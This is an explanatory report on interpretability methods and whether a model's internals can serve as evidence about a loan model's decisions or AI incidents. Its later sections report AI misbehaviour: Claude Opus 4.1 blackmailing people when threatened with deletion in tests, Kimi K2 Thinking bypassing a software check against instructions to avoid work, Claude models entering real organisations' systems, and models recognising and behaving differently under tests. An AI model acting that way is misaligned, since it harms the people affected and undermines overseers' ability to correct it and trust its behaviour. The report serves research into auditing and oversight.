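The bank runs the model on applications from people whose sex it knows and records the activations at one layer. A real layer has thousands of them, but three are enough to show the method:

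| | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Activation 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average for women | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| Average for men | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.18 |
| New applicant | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.32 |

Subtracting the men's averages from the women's gives the weights 0.6, 0 and −0.4. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results:

score = 0.6 × *a*₁ + 0 × *a*₂ − 0.4 × *a*₃

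The new applicant scores 0.32, above the midpoint of 0.08 between the two average scores, so the probe classifies her as a woman. Researchers usually let software choose the weights that best separate the groups, and they test the probe on applications it has not seen. They may also train a second probe on shuffled labels. If that one also does well, the probes are memorising their examples and reveal little about the model.

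A good probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. The language model may encode an applicant's sex only to choose between "he" and "she" in the summary. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that between 2016 and 2019 researchers built up a rich catalogue of what activations contain. It cautions that deciding what follows from the mere presence of information takes care.

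To find out whether the model uses it, the bank has to intervene. It can shift the new applicant's activations along the probe's direction until her score is 0.08, which changes them from (0.8, 0.7, 0.4) to about (0.52, 0.70, 0.58), and let the model finish running. If the recommendation changes, her sex or something closely correlated with it probably affected the recommendation. The bank should also try a shift of the same size in a random direction, in case any disturbance would have changed the answer. Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic, in O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, compares this kind of work to studying a mouse by switching a part off and seeing whether the behaviour stops.

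A negative result is harder to interpret. If the recommendation stays the same, the model may have ignored the applicant's sex, or it may have stored the same information somewhere the probe did not reach.

Probes are cheap enough for deployers to use now. Staff at Goodfire, an American startup that sells interpretability tools, told the podcast Latent Space that the Japanese company Rakuten uses their probes to spot personal data in text before it reaches other firms' systems. Rakuten could not train on real customers' data, so the probes had to learn from synthetic examples and still work on real messages in English and Japanese. Checking with probes is much faster than having a second language model check the first.

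The same arithmetic can push a model's behaviour in a chosen direction, which researchers call steering. Anthropic's researchers used it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to weaken the model's awareness that it was being tested. Nanda (2025) cites this in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as a case where a simple method worked better than complicated ones. Steering also partly addresses the worry that good test results mean little if the model recognises the tests, although nobody can be sure that steering removes all of that awareness.

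The main drawback of a probe is that somebody has to think of what to look for and find labelled examples of it. A bank that probes its model only for applicants' sex will not learn whether the model marks people down for having an employer with a foreign-sounding name.

### Sparse autoencoders

To find things nobody thought to look for, researchers need to break the activations into meaningful parts without labels. Neurons, the small units that each compute one activation, are the obvious choice, but many seem to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

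The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of activation levels. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. The pair means "dog" when the first neuron is at 0.5 and the second at 0, and "apple" when they are at 1 and 0.5. "Dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple", but this rarely matters if few concepts occur at once.

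A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this packing. It takes the model's activations *x*, rewrites them as a long list of features *f*, and then tries to rebuild the activations from the list:

*f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and training adjusts *W*, *b*, *D* and *c* to minimise

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* × (sum of the features' strengths)

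The first part of the loss is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, much as CORELS penalized each extra rule. Suppose the activations are (2, 1) and *λ* is 0.1. One feature at strength 2.2 rebuilds them as (2.0, 0.9), for a loss of 0.01 + 0.22 = 0.23. Three features with a total strength of 4 rebuild them perfectly, for a loss of 0.40. Training therefore selects the single feature, which is easier to name but slightly inaccurate.

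People or another language model then read the passages that activate each feature most strongly and name the feature. In 2024 Anthropic found millions of features in its Claude Sonnet model this way, as Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) reported. Some represented cities, chemical elements and fields of science. Features for Alcatraz and for Hitchcock's *Vertigo*, which is set in San Francisco, were near a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers checked such labels by changing the strength of features. When they turned up the bridge feature, the model mentioned the bridge in answers to unrelated questions.

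That is convincing evidence about one feature, but it is much less clear how much of the model the features cover. Anthropic's researchers had no estimate of how many features there were and thought that finding them all might take more computing power than training the model. In 2024, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions of them, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the computing power, so the autoencoder had lost a good deal of what GPT-4 had learned.

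The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only these weights. When each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, only about 30 per cent appeared in both. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* (2026) likewise describes different teams drawing maps of one model that disagreed. Two maps can differ and both be useful, but it would be a mistake to treat either as the list of concepts that the model has.

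Some of the disagreement may come from the assumption that each feature is a single direction. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, told The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* (2026) that a vision model represents a rabbit across several dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. A sparse autoencoder has to split this shape into separate features. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry* (2026) nevertheless concludes that sparse autoencoders remain useful to people who keep their limits in mind.

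A readable label is weak evidence on its own, because even networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, can produce features that score well on common measures of readability.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of the method on a practical task in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. The task was to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including disguised ones unlike those in the training examples. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. Probes that used a few autoencoder features did distinctly worse on those requests. Training the autoencoders on chat transcripts closed about half the gap, and the team cut back its research on autoencoders.

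The test suits probes, because the researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples. Anthropic's Sam Marks wrote in an online discussion that he had always treated sparse autoencoders as a fancy way of clustering activations. Clustering is still useful for someone who doesn't know what to look for. But Marks attributes only about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value to problems nobody anticipated. Someone who puts that share close to 100 per cent has less reason to be discouraged by DeepMind's result.

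### Attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers published a method for drawing the steps, called an attribution graph:

1. They train a network similar to a sparse autoencoder. It reads what goes into a layer and predicts what the layer will send out, using a small number of active features.
2. They substitute these features for the corresponding layers of the model. The result is a replacement model made largely of parts that people can name. In one test it chose the same next token as the original about half the time.
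3. For a single prompt, they add back whatever the replacement got wrong, and they copy the original's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words the model draws on at each point. The replacement now gives exactly the original's output for that prompt.
4. They calculate how much each feature contributed to each later one, by multiplying its strength by the weight of the connection. A feature at strength 2 with a connection of 0.7 contributes 1.4.
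5. They delete the weak connections and group similar features, which leaves a diagram that a person can read.

One of their examples resembles the case of the pregnant woman whom the hospital's model ranked too low. The prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has a headache, pain under her right ribs and high blood pressure, and asks which other symptom to check for. Claude 3.5 Haiku suggested asking about visual disturbances. The graph ran from the symptoms to features for pre-eclampsia, a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer, and from there to visual disturbances.

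The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers had to check it against the original. When they suppressed the pre-eclampsia features in Claude itself, its question changed to one about loss of appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem. Together, the graph and the test come close to the explanation a doctor would want, since they identify the diagnosis behind the advice and show that the advice depended on it.

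Jack Lindsey and colleagues wrote in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even those capture only a small part of what the model computed. A prompt of a few dozen words took someone a few hours to work through. The graphs also don't show why the model attended to one word rather than another, because the third step copies the attention patterns without explaining them. When a bank refuses a twenty-page application, the reason might well lie in those patterns.

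Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's own neurons describe its activations about as sparsely as autoencoder features do. They could therefore trace the model's steps through its neurons directly. This may remove one weakness of earlier work, which is that a replacement model might reach the right answer by a different route. Rudin makes the same objection to explaining one model with another.

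### Putting activations into words

Other methods translate activations into language instead of producing a diagram. A model's last layer turns activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and researchers can apply the same step to a middle layer's activations to see which tokens would score highest.

Anthropic's Jacobian lens does this with calculus. The Jacobian is a table of how much each number near the output would change if each activation in the middle layer rose slightly. The researchers average this table over many positions in many texts, multiply a new set of activations by the average, and read off the tokens with the highest scores. If someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the lens might show "Texas" in the middle layer, although the answer is "Austin". Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) reproduces a small example on an open model.

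The average can be noisy, because some positions contribute very erratic values. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sort the activations into clusters, calculate a separate table for each and learn how to combine the tables, mostly by discarding the bad ones. Their version recovers the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. They ask readers to treat the result as preliminary, like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

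The lens can show only what single tokens can express, and it gives no reasons. In a more ambitious approach, researchers train a language model to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them in full sentences. The bank could ask, "What does the model think of this applicant?" and might get the reply, "It considers her unreliable because of the gaps in her employment."

This is the easiest kind of result to understand and probably the easiest to get wrong. The second model may have worked out from the activations which application the first was reading, and then written down what a sensible person would think of it. Millicent Li and colleagues showed in 2025 that a system could pass some of the existing tests of these methods without any access to the first model's internals. The bank should therefore give a control system only the text of the application and see whether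 it gives the same reply. If the reply survives that comparison, the bank can suppress whatever in the activations stands for unreliability and see whether the recommendation changes. (Written reasoning that a model produces about itself raises similar doubts, but it does not come from reading activations.)

### The claim that neurons were readable all along

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders because they had decided that studying neurons was hopeless. Nick Cammarata helped persuade them. He co-wrote a well-known 2020 paper on the neurons of an image model and started OpenAI's 2023 project to label the neurons of a language model automatically. On 15 October 2026, now at Goodfire, he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that he and others had misread the evidence.

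Cammarata's main example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long cited it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together, but he now thinks it detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reported that the neuron also responds to foxes and the corners of pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face. He revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

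He calls the general pattern recursive generalisation, meaning that a neuron learns to respond to one thing and then to related things. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The figures that attracted most attention come from language models:

| Model and date | What was examined | Test | Result |
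|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | A written description predicts the neuron's responses well | 1.7% passed |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning | About 70% passed |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles, in a preliminary audit | One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% passed; about 7% had two related jobs; 2 to 4% not yet understood |

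A neuron's value can be positive or negative, and each direction is called a pole. Cammarata found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters and promised details in a companion paper.

The table's figures of 1.7 and 90 per cent come from different tests, so they shouldn't be read as a rise. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made this point while calling the essay solid and meaningful work. A neuron can have one main job and still respond in ways that a description of the job doesn't predict. The result depends much more on how generously the person judging interprets "one main job" than on sampling error, which is about four percentage points either way for a sample of 500.

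Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata is too generous. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he said that several of the examples still look like mixtures to him and that the essay was "not a significant update to the big picture". Some people at OpenAI were far more excited, including Ball, who wrote that the day might be among the most important in the history of deep learning, though he acknowledged in a longer essay that Cammarata "may well not be right".

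Ball's essay illustrates both the appeal and the difficulty of making models readable with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin. These seem unrelated until someone notices that they all come from Italy. But a clever person can find something in common among almost any five things. To rule that out, researchers would have to write the description first and then use it to predict the neuron's response to things they had not yet tried.

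One of Cammarata's own cases comes fairly close. He found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses. When he decoded the strings, he found words containing "pr". He had not chosen the explanation to fit the strings, which makes it much more convincing than the V shape.

Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, they are only part of a language model. The attention mechanism and the channel that carries information between layers may still store concepts in superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes mixed neurons, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one way a network might represent information. Cammarata's evidence is mostly about neurons. Balsam, his colleague at Goodfire, had already said in August that the neuron layers were fairly sparse and tractable, and that other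 parts would need other tools.

Nanda also worries about combinations of neurons. A neuron that detects pointed objects might be harmless by itself but part of something dangerous when another is also active. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, which makes more than a trillion pairs. The 2 to 4 per cent of its poles that are unexplained would number roughly 65,000 to 130,000. Cammarata replies in effect that the work gets easier as it proceeds, because understanding each neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. He calls the idea that this might be most of what people need "highly speculative".

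If most neurons have a function that a person can describe, as the essay suggests, the bank's model becomes easier to investigate. An investigator who wants to know why it refused an applicant can start with the neurons that were active and expect to recognise many of them. Recognising them does not yet give the bank a reason for the refusal.

### Complete understanding, practical use, and doubt

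Some researchers, including Cammarata, want to understand whole networks, arguing that people cannot rule out a hidden problem in a part they haven't read. Cammarata thinks that deception, for instance, may consist of many small mechanisms, and that someone who goes straight for a single deception detector will miss some of them.

Most of the large teams have moved away from this goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on safety problems. The team now judges a method by how well it does on a measurable task that stands in for its ultimate goal. This guards against a weakness in the earlier research, where a feature could look meaningful without being useful.

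Anthropic's team has made a similar change. For years it tried to explain models completely by breaking them into readable parts. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved substantially towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It did so partly because the company needs interpretability methods now to investigate why its models have misbehaved, and partly because people may soon be less able to rely on what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

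Anthropic may still be pursuing Amodei's 2027 target. Reliably detecting most problems is a practical goal, and probes and lenses may reach it sooner than a complete map would. But detecting a problem doesn't explain a decision. A car's warning light can be very reliable without showing the driver what is wrong, and someone refused by a bank wants to know why.

Other critics doubt that people will ever get full explanations. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that a model of many gigabytes or terabytes cannot be reduced to an account short enough for a person to grasp without losing most of what it does. If it could, developers would not need such a large model. They also pointed to a decade of promising methods that later disappointed, including sparse autoencoders at DeepMind. They recommended studying broad patterns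 in the activations, as meteorologists study weather systems without following each molecule of air.

The argument about size is strong against a complete explanation of a model, but weaker against an explanation of one decision. The bank only needs to know whether this applicant's sex changed this recommendation, and the answer could fit in a sentence however large the model is. A complete account might also be useful even if nobody could read all of it, provided software could search it. People would then have to trust the software, which is why Barez and colleagues list governance problems with automated interpretability.

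The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said in October 2024 that he did not expect anyone ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks, "for fundamental reasons", according to Xataka's Spanish-language article *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender cómo* (2026). He was more hopeful about building systems that reach their answers through readable steps, much as the bank could score facts with a published scorecard. He has not dismissed the field, though, and was a senior adviser on the survey by Barez and colleagues.

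The survey, published in November 2026, examines whether understanding how models work makes them safer. It treats interpretability as one method among many and lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks. A deployer faces this risk too. For example, a bank that probes its model for a representation of sex, finds none and tells a regulator that the model is fair has claimed far more than it tested. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that only 100 to 200 people reverse-engineer models full-time, so slow progress so far is not very strong evidence that the problem is impossible.

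On present evidence, the practical researchers have the stronger case. Linear probes need little compute and have beaten more elaborate methods on important tasks, and attribution graphs have explained some answers to short questions. Cammarata has given people a good reason to keep trying to understand more. None of this yet lets a bank pick any refusal and find the reasons for it.

A deployer's options now depend partly on its contract. All of these methods require access to the model's activations, and several require the ability to change them. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has both. A bank that rents a model over the internet usually receives only the output, so even a perfect method would be useless to it unless the vendor ran the tests. The bank could ask the vendor to probe for protected characteristics, report the effects of changing the activations,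 and repeat the work for each new version.

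## Whether a model's internals can serve as evidence about what went wrong

Suppose the vendor runs the tests, and a woman the bank refused sues for discrimination. The vendor's expert tells the court that he examined the model's activations and that her sex had nothing to do with the refusal. The judge can't check this by looking at the activations herself, so she has to decide how far to trust the expert and his method.

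His evidence would be most useful if it met four conditions. First, it would have to be about this refusal, because a model that doesn't usually use sex in its decisions may have used hers. Second, he would need to know how often his method gives a wrong answer. Third, another team testing the same model on the same application would have to reach the same conclusion. Fourth, the conclusion could not depend on who was paying, which is a real risk when the person running the test also picks the examples and the threshold.

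| | Linear probe, then an intervention | Sparse autoencoder features | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns one decision | Yes, for a property somebody thought to test | Yes, as a list of what was active | Yes, for some short prompts |
| Known error rate | For detecting the property, but not for showing that it mattered | No | No |
| Repeatable by another team | Mostly, if the teams share labelled examples | Poorly; about 30 per cent of features recurred in one comparison | Uncertain |
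| Hard to slant | No; the tester picks the property and examples | No; the tester labels the features | No; the tester decides what to prune and group |

An investigator who only wants leads can use any of these methods. Even one that is wrong half the time is useful if each lead takes ten minutes to check, but a court can't decide a case on evidence that unreliable.

The probe comes closest to what the court needs, but the expert may report the wrong error rate. He might truthfully say that his probe identifies applicants' sex correctly 95 per cent of the time, which measures how often he is right about what the activations contain. The court needs to know how often he is right that an applicant's sex did or didn't change the recommendation, and he could measure that only on decisions whose causes somebody already knew.

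### Practising on planted faults

Researchers can create decisions with a known cause by planting the cause themselves. In 2025 Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and had teams with different access to the model search for it. The teams' answers could be checked against the planted objective, whereas a real investigation has no known answer to check against. If the teams are about equally skilled, comparing their results also gives some idea of whether examining the model's internals helps. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) is related work on models that deliberately underperform.

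A handful of teams is too few to establish an error rate for a court, however. Even if five out of five teams found the objective, the calculation used for the bank's 3,000 clean tests would put the upper bound on their failure rate at 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45 per cent. A fault that arises by accident may also be harder to recognise than one that somebody designed.

The bank would worry just as much about false accusations. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating models' misconduct, suggests testing for these with two models that do the same bad thing, one knowingly and one by mistake. A good investigator's report would incriminate only the first. In a rough trial, an assistant had to repay a friend. One model had instructions to send the money to an address that differed from the friend's by one letter. The other repaid the friend, and the researchers then edited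 its records so that the misspelled address appeared throughout, which made both records show a payment to the same wrong address.

### A suspicious representation may not be the cause

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, and investigators find that a feature labelled "deception" was active at the time. The agent may have been planning to deceive someone, or it may have been reading a security manual that discusses deception.

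The investigators can suppress the feature and run the agent again, as Anthropic's researchers did with the pre-eclampsia features. If the break-in no longer happens, and a random disturbance of the same size doesn't prevent it, the feature probably contributed. That doesn't establish a motive, because the feature may be mislabeled or have several uses.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a milder explanation. In one, from Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.5, testers planted fake defamatory material about Anthropic in the model's search results, and the model made up different results. This looked like a lie to protect the company. Closer examination showed that the model had taken the material for a prompt injection, an outsider's attempt to insert instructions, which it had been trained to ignore. An investigator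 who found a "concealment" feature and showed that suppressing it changed the answer could have identified the cause correctly but still misjudged the motive.

Changing the prompt often reveals more than examining the activations would. In tests that threatened Claude Opus 4.1 with deletion, it blackmailed people 86 per cent of the time. When researchers removed an instruction to consider what the situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, the rate fell to 18 per cent.

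The essay also describes a longer investigation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. The researchers asked it to add an automatic check to some software and save the work, but errors already in the software blocked the save. In 13 per cent of runs the model bypassed the check, against its instructions, and its written reasoning often mentioned how much work the repairs would be. To test whether this was the real reason, the researchers reduced the number of errors, and the model bypassed the check less often. When they asked it what somebody else should do in the same position, it never recommended leaving the errors alone, so it had not misunderstood the task. They also let it choose how widely a reviewer would look at its work. A model hiding something should have preferred a narrow review after cheating, but this one never did. The researchers concluded that the model was avoiding work.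 They found no substantial evidence that it was working against its developer, but warned that it might have recognised the test.

None of that required reading activations. Internal methods are more useful when a model's text reveals little. For example, before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers steered it to weaken its awareness of being tested. If a model behaves worse when steered this way, its earlier good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test, and no one could have learned that from its good test results alone.

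### Evidence from real incidents

After agents broke into Hugging Face, METR listed what an outside investigator would need. According to The Decoder, the list includes complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour. METR wanted investigators to ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misconduct, and it expected a full inquiry to take weeks or months.

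The investigators who went to OpenAI had six days. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than that of human researchers. They could not fully check these agents or the systems they were investigating, and one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

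Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a batch, and staff found the fourth case in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. The company then searched 481 million transcripts. A first filter flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found nothing else as serious. This search was far more thorough, but it relied on one Claude model to recognise misconduct by others.

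Searching text can establish that a model entered a real system, but it is harder to establish whether the model had worked out that the system was real. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* counts a harmful act as misalignment, rather than a mistake, if the system knew that it was violating the user's intent. A probe trained to distinguish real targets from simulated ones might help show whether the model recognized the target as real, particularly if changing what the probe detected also changed whether the model attacked.

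Investigators can use a model's internals as evidence only if they can replay the incident. A company's logs usually hold text rather than activations, so someone has to run the same model on the same input to reproduce the activations. That requires the exact version of the weights, the full message history and, for an agent, a copy of the files it was using. Even then, a website the agent visited may have changed. In the bank's case, if the vendor has deleted the version that refused the applicant, investigators can't recover this evidence.

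### When two explanations fit equally well

Two competent teams can replay the same decision and still explain it differently. Imagine a tiny network that decides which loan applications need a manual check. It looks for a payslip and a bank statement, and should send an application for checking if exactly one of them is present. It has four neurons:

- *a* counts the documents, so it is 0, 1 or 2
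- *b* is 1 if both documents are present
- *c* is 1 if there is only a payslip
- *d* is 1 if there is only a bank statement

The network computes

score = *a* − 2*b* + *c* + *d*

and sends the application for checking if the score is above 0.5.

| Documents | *a* − 2*b* | *c* + *d* | Full score | Manual check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Payslip only | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
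| Bank statement only | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

A self-employed applicant with a bank statement but no payslip complains that the network singles out people like him. The bank's expert deletes *c* and *d*, finds that every decision stays the same, and testifies that the network only counts documents. The applicant's expert deletes *a* and *b* instead, also finds no change, and testifies that the network has a neuron devoted to people without payslips. Each expert has found a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own, and has shown that the network makes the same decisions without the other's circuit.

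Anyone who sees the whole formula can tell that both circuits are operating, but trained networks are harder to interpret. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the same task, exclusive or. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could list every possible circuit, and 85 of them reproduced the behaviour perfectly. The neurons in each circuit could stand for different combinations of logical steps. An average of about 536 interpretations fitted each circuit, which gives more than 45,000 explanations of the network.

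Interventions did not settle which algorithm the network used. The researchers also took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched their intermediate steps, meaning that altering a step always had the same effect as altering the matching neurons. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, which gives some reason to hope that language models are less ambiguous, because they perform many tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks differ drastically from language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at a larger scale has to show why.

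*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem in language models, where circuits found from different versions of the same task can share few connections and work poorly on each other's examples. It suggests that a model may use different mechanisms for different examples of one task. An expert might therefore study a thousand typical applications and find a circuit that played no part in the refusal before the court.

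Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts the model's behavior and lets people change that behavior. Such an explanation is often good enough. If the judge asks whether the self-employed applicant would have avoided the manual check by sending a payslip, both experts answer yes. They disagree only about whether the network singled him out in reaching its decision. Internal evidence is therefore more reliable about what would have happened in other circumstances than about how the model actually reached its answer.

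### Who gets to look inside

Deployers that rent a model have what auditors call black-box access, meaning they see only its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs more than this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an informative audit. It also credits black-box access with letting auditors question the actual system as often as they like without having to know how it works. But the paper goes too far in saying the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, since a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

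An outsider who wants more than this usually needs the developer's permission. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The following month, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal tools much like that of its own risk teams. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can redact information in a few categories, but METR can publicly dispute those redactions. METR cannot see some details of the models' architecture, which could make it harder to trace a decision from layer to layer.

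Anthropic compared METR's employee-level access to the work of examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. It also said that an evaluator needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison makes the arrangement sound more independent than it is, because a bank doesn't choose its examiner. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that access still depends on company policy.

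In METR's first major assessment under such terms, four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers at least know which conclusions depended on the missing evidence, but another team can't repeat the analysis from the published version, and a court would have to take much of it on trust.

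OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on narrower terms. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

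Goodfire's assignment is the most relevant here because its researchers will analyse models' internals during training. Their findings will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Zvi Mowshowitz says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this seems a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but a court should treat a supplier's report differently from an independent examiner's.

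These evaluators study dangerous behaviour in the most advanced models, so they won't investigate why one woman was refused a loan. Her lawyers and the bank's could still limit the vendor's influence by agreeing, before anyone runs the test, on the property to look for, the examples, the size of the intervention and how much the recommendation would have to change to count. Kroll and colleagues' commitments, which work like digital sealed envelopes, would then let the vendor prove that it had run the test on the same model that was used in her case.

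### Whether a partial reading is better than none

Critics worry that incomplete readings of a model's internals will make people too confident. A bank whose probe finds no sign that its model encodes a person's sex may run fewer behavioural tests, and a vendor that has tried ten probes may publish only the one that found nothing. Explanations in plain language are especially persuasive, but they can still be wrong, as the rationale for radical mastectomy was.

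Defenders reply that weak evidence from a model's internals still adds something to behavioural testing. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 lending models use applicants' sex. A behavioural test catches 70 of those 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900. Of the 840 models that pass, 30, or 3.6 per cent, use sex. The bank then applies a poor internal test, which catches only 60 per cent of the remaining models that use sex and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the rest. Of the 660 models that pass both tests, 12, or 1.8 per cent, use sex, which is about half the share after the behavioural test alone.

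This works only if the internal test can catch models that the behavioural test missed. If it missed the same 30, it would reject 162 sound models and no bad ones, and the bank would become more confident even though the share of bad models among those that passed had risen to 4.4 per cent. Internal readings are most valuable where behavioural tests tend to fail together, as they do when a model recognises that it is being tested. Nobody knows the real error rates for a model like the bank's, so a clean reading is a poor reason to test less, though a suspicious one is a good reason to investigate further.

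Anthropic faced a larger version of this problem when it assessed its own models. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, using evidence including experience with earlier models, an examination of how Anthropic trained the current ones and direct assessments of their behaviour. The report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would weaken more than one part of the argument.

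METR reviewed that argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of their training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

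## Whether the explanations given to affected people are true

Most people whom a bank refuses a loan never have an expert witness examine the decision. They get a letter with two or three reasons, and from it they have to decide whether to correct a mistake, change something and reapply, or sue. The letter helps them decide only if the reasons are true, and Vredenburgh's moral case for giving reasons also depends on their being true. Lenders in the EU and the United States are legally required to give true reasons, but it is much less certain that they can do so for a model they don't understand.

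### What European law requires

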